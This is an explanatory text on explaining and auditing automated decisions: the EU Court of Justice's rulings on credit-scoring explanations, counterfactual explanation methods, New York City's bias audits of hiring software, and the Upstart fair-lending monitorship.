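The Court of Justice of the European Union first dealt with a similar case from Germany, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a loan to a person known as OQ after receiving a negative report from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. According to the judgment, SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined its methods, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that it made no decisions, because its clients chose whom to accept.

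The German court that referred the case saw a gap in this argument. If only the lender makes the decision, only the lender has to explain the logic, which it doesn't know. The agency knows the logic but doesn't have to explain it to anyone.

The Court of Justice closed the gap in December 2023 by holding that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the client "draws strongly" on it when making, carrying out or ending a contract. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the finding behind the ruling, that an insufficient score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

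The ruling also made credit agencies subject to Article 22 of the GDPR. It bars decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone, unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. If the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. If an agency's clients treat the score as one consideration among many, the agency could still argue that those clients do not draw strongly on it.

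### What the Court required

The Court of Justice ruled in CK's case on 27 February 2025. It began by comparing translations, since every language version of an EU law counts equally. The English word "meaningful" is "useful" in French and Dutch, "relevant" in Romanian and "important" in Polish. The court decided that these meanings complement one another. For "logic", the Czech text has a word for procedure and the Polish text a word for principles, and the ruling uses both.

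In its own summary, the Court of Justice of the European Union says people have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to reach a specific result. The person must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how. The explanation must also be concise and easy to follow, and the company cannot refuse to give one because the system is complex.

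A company cannot meet this standard by sending a complex formula or by describing every step of the calculation in detail. The Vienna expert had taken nearly the opposite view, that CK could understand her profile only with the formula and the functions that turn data into values. These views can be reconciled because the expert was considering what someone would need to check the score, while the Court was considering what an ordinary person could follow.

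The Court suggested that, for credit profiling, national judges might accept a counterfactual explanation, which tells people to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result. The Court did not make this form of explanation compulsory or say that it would always be enough.

The Advocate General had proposed a stricter test. According to AlgoSoc, his opinion called for enough information to verify objectively that the method and criteria led to the result, but not for disclosure of the algorithm. AlgoSoc doubted that an explanation could be that verifiable and still simple enough for a layperson, and thought the test might push companies towards less complex models. The Court's answer to the Vienna court contains no such separate test, so a company can probably keep a complex model if it can explain it truthfully. The words "actually applied" still rule out a plausible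 but false account of the model.

Somebody has to be able to check for that, even when a company considers part of the explanation a trade secret. The company must now give that part to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Austria had a rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that the GDPR precludes such a rule.

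The Vienna court had already pointed out that if only an official sees the details, the person cannot check them, which makes the decision harder to contest. The person has to rely on the authority having the time and expertise to test a scoring model. But an authority can demand the formula and 25 comparable cases without publishing anyone's finances, and it is more likely than CK to know how to evaluate them.

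The Austrian authority quickly wrote to the trade body for financial service providers. In its letter of 11 March 2025, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025) said it would expect a high standard from then on. A general description of the scoring method would probably not be enough, because the answer had to address the individual's own case. The authority also warned that it could fine companies that did not comply.

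### What a company has to keep

Suppose a request like CK's arrives eight months after the refusal, when the applicant has moved house and paid off a card, and the company has updated its model twice. Running the applicant's current data through the current model would not explain the original refusal.

To explain the old decision, the company needs a record of the inputs as they were that day, where each one came from, the version of the model, and the score it sent to its client. It must also keep the code that prepared the data, such as the rule that puts an address into one of several bands. The Vienna expert's list is too technical to be an explanation, but it would be a good specification for this record.

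The company also has to be able to rerun the decision. If the stored inputs and model do not reproduce the recorded score, something in the log is wrong, and any explanation based on it is suspect. A rerun might have resolved the contradiction in CK's case by showing whether the good score she received was the one that led to the refusal.

The GDPR limits how long companies may store personal data, but the judgment does not prescribe a retention period. A company that deletes its inputs after a month would find it hard to explain a decision from the previous year, but one that keeps them for a decade would have to justify storing them for so long.

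The last step is to put the result into plain words. For the invented applicant who scored 580 in the chapter on US credit law, an explanation might read: "We used two facts about you, the length of your credit history and the share of your card limit you had borrowed. A short history and high card use both lowered your score. With low card use, you would have scored 650." This covers which data the company used, how it used them and how a change in them would have affected the score.

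It does not tell the applicant whether 650 would have been enough. In an arrangement like SCHUFA's, the agency calculates the score but the client may set the pass mark, so neither can explain the whole refusal without the other. A phone company that buys scores would therefore benefit from a contract requiring the agency to supply explanations that take account of the company's pass mark.

### How software finds a counterfactual

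The model that gave this applicant 580 points has only six possible combinations of inputs, so a person can read a counterfactual from its table of scores. If the pass mark is 640, the applicant, who has a short history and high card use, would have passed with low card use (650) or a long history (660). A medium history alone would not have been enough (600). Both successful changes are true explanations of the refusal, but the applicant can change only card use soon.

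A real model has far too many combinations to read off. Ten inputs with ten possible values each give 10 billion. Software therefore treats the task as a search for the smallest change that produces the desired result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2018), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, proposed a widely used version, partly as a way to give people reasons under the GDPR without disclosing the model. For each candidate, the software calculates

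λ × (candidate's score − target score)² + distance from the applicant

and looks for the candidate with the lowest total. The first part penalises candidates that miss the target, and the second penalises those that differ a lot from the real applicant. The number λ (lambda) sets how much the first part counts.

For the applicant with 580 points, the target is 640 and λ is 0.01. A change in card use counts as a distance of 1, a move from short to medium history as 1, and a move from short to long as 2.

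| Change | Score | Penalty for missing 640 | Distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 580 | 36 | 0 | 36 |
| Medium history | 600 | 16 | 1 | 17 |
| Low card use | 650 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Long history | 660 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Low card use, medium history | 660 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Low card use, long history | 700 | 36 | 3 | 39 |

Low card use has the lowest total, 2. If λ were 0.0001, the penalties would shrink to almost nothing and "None", which is no explanation, would have the lowest total. Software deals with this by raising λ until the best candidate passes. The squared penalty is the same for scores of 700 and 580, because both miss 640 by 60 points. That is odd for a loan but harmless here, since the aim is to find a case near the pass mark.

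The engineer chooses the distances, and that choice can change the answer. If a change in card use counted as 6 instead of 1, its total would be 7, and a long history would be closer, at 6. Wachter and colleagues suggested scaling each input by how much it typically varies in the data, so that a €1,000 change in income does not automatically count as bigger than one extra missed payment. This is sensible, but it measures how unusual a change is in the population rather than how hard it is for the applicant. Feature attribution has a similar weakness, because its ranking of reasons depends on the reference case the lender picks.

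Engineers can add rules, for example that an applicant's age cannot go down, or that the software should suggest only changes a person could make within a year. Such rules help someone who wants a loan next spring, but they can hide what matters most to someone who wants to contest the refusal. The model might, for instance, also have taken 60 points off for the applicant's postcode, so that with a different postcode the applicant would have scored exactly 640 and passed. A filter for practical advice would drop this explanation, because few people move house to get credit, and the applicant would hear only about card use. But a postcode can be a proxy for ethnicity, so it may be the best ground for a complaint.

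Since the Court wants people to understand which of their data a company used, a single practical counterfactual seems like a weak answer to a request under Article 15. A safer answer would list all the inputs and give several counterfactuals, including some based on factors the applicant cannot change.

Even a good counterfactual describes a past decision and does not guarantee the outcome of the next one. If the applicant pays down the card and reapplies after the company has retrained its model, low card use may no longer earn 650 points.

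### Do explanations help the people who receive them?

The Court assumed that a concise explanation helps people to understand and challenge a decision. Psychologists and computer scientists have tested parts of that assumption.

*Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (Cheng, Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) tested different explanations of a university admissions algorithm on 199 online participants. People understood the algorithm better if they could change an applicant's details and watch the result, or if they could see the algorithm's inner workings. The interactive version helped more but took longer. Neither made people trust the algorithm more.

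The results for counterfactuals are less encouraging. In *Features of Explainability*, Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) asked 127 volunteers to predict the decisions of a simple AI system. Volunteers who had seen counterfactual explanations predicted better than those who had seen none, but no better than those who had seen ordinary causal explanations ("because you asked for a high amount"). They were still more satisfied with the counterfactuals and trusted them more. Volunteers understood categories more easily than continuous quantities, but many inputs to credit scoring are amounts of money or lengths of time.

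Celar and Byrne (2023) found a similar split in four experiments with 731 participants, reported in *How People Reason with Counterfactual and Causal Explanations for AI Decisions in Familiar and Unfamiliar Domains*. Participants rated counterfactuals as more helpful than causal explanations, but predicted the system's decisions no more accurately with them. When participants made their own decisions instead, counterfactuals improved their accuracy more than causal explanations did.

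These results support the common objection that explanations placate people more than they empower them. If counterfactuals make customers more satisfied but don't improve their understanding more than a plain statement of the cause would, a company has a commercial reason to prefer counterfactuals, and a customer may drop a justified complaint. Edwards and Veale (2017), in *Slave to the Algorithm?*, also argue that a right to an explanation puts the burden on individuals, who mostly lack the time and expertise to use that right. CK, for example, had to go through an authority and several courts over €10 a month.

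Defenders of counterfactuals can reply that causal explanations are too high a standard to compare them with. Before the ruling, the realistic alternative was a bare score, and counterfactuals did improve people's predictions compared with no explanation. CK's experience can also support this reply, because the company's disclosure of a good score that did not fit the refusal gave the Vienna court grounds to suspect that the information was false.

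There is less evidence on whether explanations help people contest decisions. *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws, Balayn and colleagues, 2023) tested loan scenarios on 267 people. Explanations made participants feel better informed, and a chance to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer. But because the study measured how fair the process seemed, it could not show whether anyone would have spotted a wrong decision and got it changed, which is what the right in the GDPR is for. A lender that tests its notices on customers should therefore ask them what the model would decide for a slightly different applicant, as well as whether they found the notice helpful.

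### Article 86 and the proposed changes to the GDPR

The GDPR right has a large gap where a human makes the decision. If a loan officer weighs an applicant's score against the rest of the file and refuses the loan, the decision is not solely automated, and the lender can argue that it does not have to explain the logic. Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers many such cases. It lets people ask the organisation using a high-risk system, called the deployer, for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

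The right applies to most of the sensitive uses the Act lists, including credit and hiring, but not to critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so it supplements the GDPR.

Article 86 also requires a different kind of explanation. According to De Cooman's French-language commentary on the SCHUFA ruling, it concerns the AI system's role and use in the procedure, whereas the GDPR concerns the system's underlying logic. In De Cooman's reading, when a human has effective control over each individual decision, Article 86 applies instead of the GDPR's right to information. The applicant could then learn that the score counted heavily and the officer's interview hardly at all, but not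 why the score was 580. Adding a human reviewer would in effect let a lender explain less about its model, but only if the reviewer has real control, because under the SCHUFA ruling the GDPR right still applies when the lender simply follows the score.

Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but people probably cannot rely on it before December 2027, because the EU has postponed the high-risk rules for the listed uses until then. The article is in a different chapter from those rules, but it covers only systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, and the postponed rules include that classification.

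In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 of the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. The new text would replace the right not to be subject to fully automated decisions with rules on when companies may make them. It would also clarify that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it, which would make automated lending easier to justify. The proposal leaves the words "meaningful information about the logic involved" in Article 15, so companies would still have to explain the results.

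Another part of the proposal would let companies refuse access requests from people who abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. The Court of Justice already allows some such refusals. Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice clarifies concept of ‘abusive’ request for access* reports a ruling of 19 March 2026 that a company may refuse a request made solely to seek compensation for an alleged breach of the GDPR. That ruling should not affect a person in CK's position, because the Court regards helping people to contest an automated decision as the main purpose of the explanation, as the excerpts on datenrecht.ch, a Swiss data-law site, show.

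## New York City's bias audits for hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city council passed in 2021, covers employers that use certain software to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. They must have an outside auditor compare how people of each sex and ethnicity fare, and must publish the figures. These figures describe groups, whereas credit law and the GDPR give a rejected person reasons for one decision. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, call Local Law 144 the first law to set up third-party audits of AI systems.

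The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced the law since 5 July 2023, and its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the detailed rules. An employer may not use a tool whose last audit is more than a year old. It must post a summary of the audit on the jobs section of its website, including the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group and the results. It must also notify applicants who live in the city at least 10 business days before it uses the tool, and tell them which qualifications or characteristics the tool assesses.

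The rule doesn't require employers to offer an alternative to the software. Their notice must only explain how to request an alternative process or a reasonable accommodation under other laws, if one is available. The law firm DLA Piper's summary, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), goes further than the rule when it mentions a right to "opt out" of the software.

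### Which tools the law covers

The law covers software that uses machine learning or similar techniques to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Under DCWP's rule, this means the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way, such as a recruiter's judgment.

An engineer cannot tell from a tool's code whether the law applies, because that depends on how much weight the employer gives the tool's score. Suppose two employers buy the same tool for scoring résumés. One gives the score a weight of 50%, a manager's rating 30% and a written test 20%. It needs an audit because the score outweighs every other criterion. The other employer gives the score and the manager's rating 40% each, so it doesn't need an audit.

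The law also applies only if a computer determines at least some of the inputs or their weights. It doesn't cover a scorecard whose points a person set by hand, and Groves and colleagues observe that this is true even if that person meant to discriminate. DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), also excludes software that searches a résumé bank or invites people to apply, because those people are not yet applicants. The law covers only jobs tied to an office in the city.

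Civil society groups had asked the city to drop the "substantially assist" condition because it would let employers declare themselves exempt. Software vendors and large employers lobbied for a narrow definition, and the condition stayed.

### How auditors calculate the results

If a tool sorts applicants into those who advance and those who don't, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and divides it by the rate of the most-selected group to get the impact ratio. The auditor does this for the two sexes, for seven ethnic categories and for the 14 combinations of the two. These are some of the figures from the example in DCWP's rule:

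| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,390 | 667 | 48% | 1.00 |
| Women | 1,181 | 555 | 47% | 0.98 |
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.81 |
| Black women | 164 | 75 | 45.7% | 0.88 |
| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

The comparison by sex shows almost no difference, while the combinations show that Black men advance about four-fifths as often as white men.

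Many tools give each applicant a score and leave the employer to set the cutoff. For these tools, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample and calculates each group's scoring rate, the share of its members who score above that median. A group's impact ratio is its scoring rate divided by the highest scoring rate of any group.

The median can be a poor substitute for the cutoff an employer actually uses. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and they are 16 men and 4 women, the selection rates are 16% and 4% and the ratio is 0.25. The published audit would still show a ratio of 1. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, count this mismatch among the main weaknesses of the 116 audits they examined, which employers and vendors had published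 in 44 reports by November 2024. Some auditors have the same doubts. Fleischer-Black, in the September 2023 trade-press article *NYC AI Audit Law*, reported that the auditors for Morgan Stanley and NBCUniversal had each stated that they would have assessed something different but had followed the law.

### An audit that nobody can fail

Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, and DCWP states in its answers to employers that the law requires no specific action on the results. In another example in the rule, Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33 on a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". An employer with that result could publish it and keep using the tool.

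New York took its ratio calculation from older federal guidelines on employee selection but left out their threshold of 0.8. Under the federal guidelines, enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, the employment-law term for disparate impact. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that handles job discrimination, has called this four-fifths guideline "merely a rule of thumb". A ratio above or below 0.8 does not settle whether an employer broke the law.

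In practice, employers brought back the four-fifths threshold. Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 people who worked on these audits, and most of the auditors among them described the threshold as a flawed target that they had to address because their clients wanted it. The clients had good reason to want this, since anyone can use a published ratio of 0.6 to support a discrimination claim under federal, state or city law.

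The federal part of that threat may be weakening. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) writes that the Trump administration is attacking the disparate-impact provisions of the Civil Rights Act. Burrows, a former EEOC chair, thinks any screening device should be judged by whether it measures what the job requires.

An impact ratio does not show whether hiring software predicts job performance, because the calculation uses no information about anyone's work. Software that picked applicants at random from a large pool would have a ratio close to 1 but would be useless to the employer. A typing test for typists might have a ratio of 0.75 and still predict performance well. To check whether the software predicts performance, the employer would have to compare applicants' scores with how well they later did the job, which it can observe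 only for those it hired. The city's audit does not include this comparison.

### One applicant more or less

Suppose a tool selects 12 of 40 men and 7 of 30 women. The selection rates are 30% and 23.3%, and the impact ratio is 0.78, just below four-fifths. If the tool selected one more woman, the women's rate would be 26.7% and the ratio 0.89, which would change a result that would worry a lawyer into one that looks fine.

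Chance alone often produces such results. If a lottery gave each of these 70 people a 30% chance of selection, one sex or the other would have a ratio below 0.8 about 53% of the time. With 4,000 men and 3,000 women, this would practically never happen.

The five audits that Fleischer-Black compared fit this pattern. Morgan Stanley's covered 263,064 applications, and its lowest ratio was 0.90. The Hartford, an insurer, had audits for two jobs with 140 and 136 applications, and some of its ratios were as low as 0.33. Its auditor warned that samples this small could make the ratios "volatile or meaningless". Morgan Stanley's larger pool makes its ratios less noisy but doesn't prove that its tool is fairer.

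The rule tries to deal with small groups by letting auditors leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, though they must still report its size and its selection or scoring rate. But a percentage is a poor measure of whether a group is too small. In a pool of 140 applicants, a group of three is just over 2%, so the auditor has to include it. NBCUniversal's audit covered 4.1 million applications from several employers, and in a pool of that size an auditor could leave out a group of 80,000. (NBCUniversal's auditor left out none.)

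The choice of comparison group also makes the ratios noisier. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that analysts traditionally decide which groups to compare before they look at the data, whereas the city's method compares every group with the one that has the highest rate. With 14 combinations, some of them tiny, a group may have the highest rate by chance, which lowers every other group's ratio. In the "culture fit" example, two groups tie for the highest scoring rate, and one of them has four people.

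### Missing, pooled and invented data

Auditors can only compare outcomes for applicants whose sex and ethnicity they know, and many applicants don't say. In 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues studied, this information was missing for some applicants, and in several it was missing for more than half. The rule requires a count of these applicants but leaves them out of the ratios.

To see how much they could matter, the researchers calculated the highest and lowest rate each group could have. If a group has *n* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and *x* further applicants are of unknown identity, the group's true selection rate lies between

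s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x).

Both figures assume that all the unknown applicants belong to the group. The lower figure assumes that the tool rejected them all, and the upper figure assumes that it selected them all. Suppose the example in which the tool selected 12 of 40 men and 7 of 30 women also had 10 applicants of unknown sex. The women's rate could be anywhere from 7/40 (17.5%) to 17/40 (42.5%). Dividing by the men's 30% gives an impact ratio between 0.58 and 1.42, so the audit no longer shows which sex had the higher selection rate.

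The lower limit was below 0.8 for 70% of the ratios the researchers could test this way. They acknowledge that the applicants whose group was unknown are unlikely to all belong to the same one. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. That is probably closer to the truth, but still too high for a published ratio of 0.9 to be reassuring.

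US lenders often estimate missing data on race from names and addresses, but DCWP forbids this in bias audits. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that it happens anyway. One client with no data on gender assumed a 50/50 split because the national population is divided that way.

An employer with little data can use an audit of pooled data from several employers, provided that it contributed its own records or has never used the tool before. The employers don't have to be hiring for similar jobs. Pooling reduces the noise, but it can also hide a problem at one company. Suppose nine large employers together select 2,700 of 9,000 men and 2,700 of 9,000 women, while a tenth selects 30 of 100 men and 12 of 100 women. The tenth employer's impact ratio for women is 0.4, but it can post the pooled ratio of 0.99 (2,712 of 9,100 women compared with 2,730 of 9,100 men).

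Readers usually cannot tell how much of an employer's own data went into its audit. Gerchick and colleagues found matching results in the reports that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted on tools from the vendor HireVue, and thought the reports were probably based on the same analyses. The rules may well allow this, but a job seeker who compares two of these employers could be reading the same results for both.

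If there isn't enough historical data for a statistically significant audit, an auditor may use test data. DCWP has set no standard for statistical significance or for test data. About 16% of the reports relied on test data, and in some cases the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random-number generator. Random scores favour no group, so such an audit will tend to show little bias whatever the real tool does. In another case, every group had exactly the same selection rate.

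In 54% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor follows the city's formula and divides by the highest rate.

### Why most employers publish nothing

In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (about 3%). These numbers are surprisingly low given how widely companies use hiring software.

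The lack of a posted audit doesn't show that an employer broke the law. The employer may use no such tool, or may have decided, rightly or wrongly, that its tool is out of scope. It may have sent its notices by email, which the law allows. Or it may never have heard of the law, may still be looking for an auditor, may have put the report where nobody can find it, or may have seen its results and decided that a fine was the smaller risk. An outsider can't tell these cases apart. The researchers call this "null compliance", and point out that one can measure how many employers comply but not how many fail to.

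One auditor told Fleischer-Black that several clients had dropped their plans for an audit after the final rule appeared in April 2023, because they thought their recruiters were involved enough that the software didn't outweigh other factors. A lawyer said other companies had discussed switching off the tools for jobs in New York, but didn't know whether any had done it. Fleischer-Black also heard that some companies took "publishing" the results to mean showing them only to candidates. DCWP's rule seems to exclude that reading, since it requires employers to make the summary publicly available on their websites.

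The argument about human involvement is harder to assess. If software ranks 500 résumés and recruiters read only the top 30, people make the final choice, but the software alone has rejected 470 applicants. One lawyer told Fleischer-Black that the law arguably still applies to the employer, because nobody considered anything besides the software's ranking for those 470. The city's answers to employers support that reading, since the city counts screening at any stage as an employment decision. A company that relies on its recruiters' judgment should therefore check how often they open low-ranked applications.

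Employers also had a financial reason not to publish audit results. The law sets penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, and Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, far less than a large discrimination case can cost. No federal body has promised that companies won't face claims over the results they publish.

This may also explain why the published results look so good. Gerchick and colleagues report that 96% of the 386 ratios in Wright's sample exceeded 0.8. An employer with bad figures has more reason to conclude that the law does not apply to it, so the published audits probably come from the companies with the least to hide. In their own larger sample, Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. The two results are easy to reconcile. A full audit has 23 ratios, three of which are 1 by definition because they belong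 to the top groups. If each of the other 20 had a 4% chance of falling below 0.8, then 56% of audits would contain at least one that did. (This is only a rough check, because the groups overlap.)

### What changed in products and contracts

The law requires employers to arrange an audit, but vendors usually have the data. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that vendors were one of the biggest obstacles to compliance. Other auditors could not get the records they needed because of non-disclosure agreements between vendors and their clients.

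An employer is in a much better position to solve this before it signs the contract. The contract needs to give an independent auditor access to each applicant's score or result, the date, and any sex and ethnicity the applicant reported, and to require the vendor to deliver these records in time for the yearly renewal. Recording the tool's version would also help. Gerchick and colleagues had trouble interpreting changes between the 2023 and 2024 audits of the same product because they couldn't tell whether the product had changed.

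Many vendors commissioned the audits themselves. The law allows a vendor to commission an independent audit of its own tool and share it with customers, and a new customer can rely on that audit without contributing any data. Vendors can also use the audits in their marketing. According to Gerchick and colleagues, one vendor told customers that its audit had ensured that "any biases" had no influence on its screening features, although the public version of the audit didn't appear to give the number of applicants in each group.

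Auditors have some room to produce a flattering result. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that the city's guidance barely mentions how to sample data, and that someone acting in bad faith could easily pick the rows that "would give stellar results". Employers can also shop around for an auditor, since the city keeps no list of approved ones. Some early audits were done by another department of the same company, although DCWP's rule bars anyone the employer employs from being the auditor.

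The audits had modest benefits. One auditor said the audit led clients to write a single document describing their AI system. Other auditors used it to sell help with data management and staff training, which paid better than the audit. None of this required a vendor to change a model. Employers could most reliably avoid a bad result by changing how much weight they gave the score.

### The state's review and a new commissioner

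In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DCWP had examined 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Both write for DCI, a consulting firm that sells these audits.

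According to DLA Piper, DCWP had not used its own formal workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 line to report problems with hiring software, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP, and one caller was told to complain to the employer.

All 32 companies had already published audits, and DCWP had taken their names from work by academics and civil liberties researchers. Checking only companies that have published audits can reveal a badly done audit, but it can't find an employer that uses a tool and publishes nothing. Complaints are unlikely to expose such employers, because an applicant who gets no notice has no obvious way of knowing that software was involved.

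DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to check whether employers renew their audits each year, consult the technology office, and ask for demonstrations of tools. Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to research why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

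Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, has been the agency's commissioner for most of 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, reports that the mayor has increased the agency's budget and staff and that the agency has a new research and data analysis division. The firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, a newspaper report from October, describes Levine's AI strategy as emphasising the enforcement of existing laws.

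New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how automated hiring tools and other algorithms affect employees. Hoodline (2026) reported that in May a council member filed a bill to create an AI oversight office inside DCWP with its own complaints portal.

It is unclear whether any of this has led to fines under Local Law 144. When employers have published nothing, a larger DCWP staff could now ask them which tools they use and how much weight they give the scores. DCWP declined to do this in 2025.

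## Upstart's lending model: the search for a less discriminatory version

New York's audits produce a ratio, but the employer doesn't have to act on it. US anti-discrimination law has traditionally required more of lenders. If a lender's model disadvantaged a protected group, the lender had to show a business need for it, and could still lose in court if a less discriminatory model would have met that need. Outsiders rarely see a company look for such a model. The best-documented case is Upstart, an online platform that uses machine learning to assess and price personal loans for banks and investors.

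Upstart's model used applicants' education as well as their credit files, which the company said let it lend to more people. Upstart told the CFPB that the model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model, with average interest rates 16% lower (KPBS, 2020). But in February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, concluded that Upstart charged otherwise similar applicants more if they had attended certain colleges with mostly Black or many Hispanic students. Upstart disputed this.

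Upstart still changed the model, replacing the average admission test scores it had used to group colleges with graduates' incomes. It also began to compare minority-serving colleges, where at least 80% of students belong to one minority group, only with each other. Suppose graduates of these colleges earn $40,000 on average and graduates of other colleges earn $50,000. A minority-serving college whose graduates earn $44,000 then counts the same as a college in the other group whose graduates earn $55,000, because each is 10% above its group's average.

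In December 2020 Upstart agreed with the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil-rights law organisation, that the law firm Relman Colfax would test its model. The agreement made the firm a "neutral, independent, third-party monitor" for two years from its first report (NAACP Legal Defense Fund, 2020). The work took until March 2024. The CFPB was separately requiring Upstart to test its model for adverse impact and to research less discriminatory versions.

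Relman Colfax published four reports. *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021) describes the methods, and two later reports with the same title (2022, 2024) give the main results and the final disagreement.

### The three-step test

A court or a lender tests a model for disparate impact by asking three questions in order:

1. Does the model put a protected group at a disproportionate disadvantage?
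2. If so, does the model serve a legitimate business need?
3. If it does, would a less discriminatory alternative also serve that need?

In a lawsuit, the person suing must prove the first and third points, and the lender must prove the second. A large disparity alone therefore does not make a model illegal, and a lender can still lose after showing that its model predicts defaults well.

At the first step, the monitor did not adjust for credit scores or other accepted measures of creditworthiness. Adjusting for them would have assumed that no fairer measures could replace them, which the third step is meant to test.

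### Estimating race from a name and an address

Outside mortgages, US lenders usually don't know their applicants' race, because Regulation B generally bars them from asking. Upstart and the monitor estimated race using a common method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). For each group, BISG multiplies the share of people with the applicant's surname who belong to that group by the share of the group's population that lives in the applicant's neighbourhood. It then scales the results to add up to 100%.

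Suppose there are only two groups, 40% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60% are white, and the applicant's neighbourhood is home to 3 in every 100,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 100,000 white Americans. Multiplying the surname and neighbourhood figures gives 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for Black and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for white, so the applicant has a 1.2 / (1.2 + 0.6) = 67% chance of being Black. The monitor would count this person as two thirds of a Black applicant and one third of a white one. Another approach assigns people to a group only if the probability reaches a cutoff such as 80%, which would leave this applicant out.

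BISG can give the wrong disparity even when its probabilities are exactly right. In a hypothetical group of 300 applicants with the same surname and neighbourhood, 200 are Black and 100 are white. The lender approves 80 of the Black applicants (40%) and 60 of the white ones (60%), so the true impact ratio is 0.67. BISG gives all 300 applicants the same probabilities, so it assigns two thirds of the 140 approvals to the Black group and one third to the white group. This makes both approval rates 46.7% and the estimated ratio 1.

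In real data, with thousands of surnames and neighbourhoods, the method picks up differences between them but misses differences among people who share both. If Black applicants do worse than white applicants with the same surname and neighbourhood, the estimated disparity will be too small, and if they do better it will be too large. The monitor didn't test outcomes for American Indian, Alaska Native or multiracial applicants, because BISG is too unreliable for these groups.

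### What the monitor found

Upstart's model first predicts how likely an applicant is to default or repay early. A second stage turns the prediction into an interest rate, and a third rejects the applicant if that rate exceeds every eligible lender's maximum. A disparity can therefore appear in interest rates or in rejections, depending partly on those maximums.

For refusals, the monitor used the impact ratio, as in New York's hiring audits, but set the threshold at 0.90 instead of four-fifths. Relman Colfax reasoned that an automated credit model is easier to rerun and adjust than most hiring procedures, so the search for alternatives should start sooner. In data from early 2021, the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90. Women were approved at a lower rate than men, but their ratio was above the threshold. A year later the results were similar, except that Hispanic applicants, who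 had been approved at a slightly higher rate than white applicants, were now approved at a lower rate, with a ratio still above 0.90.

The public reports leave out the ratios, so readers can't tell whether the ratio for Black applicants was 0.89 or 0.60, which is a serious gap in a project meant to inform the public.

To compare interest rates, the monitor divided the difference between two groups' average rates by the standard deviation, a measure of how much rates vary among all applicants. If Black applicants' rates averaged 24% and white applicants' 22%, with a standard deviation of 8 points, the result would be 0.25. The monitor treated anything up to 0.30 as too small to pursue. Black, Hispanic and female applicants all had some disadvantage on price, but none above 0.30. In the Student Borrower Protection Center's *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* (2024), Upstart's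 head of government affairs described this as a finding that the model "does not lead to pricing disparities", which is a stronger claim than what the monitor found.

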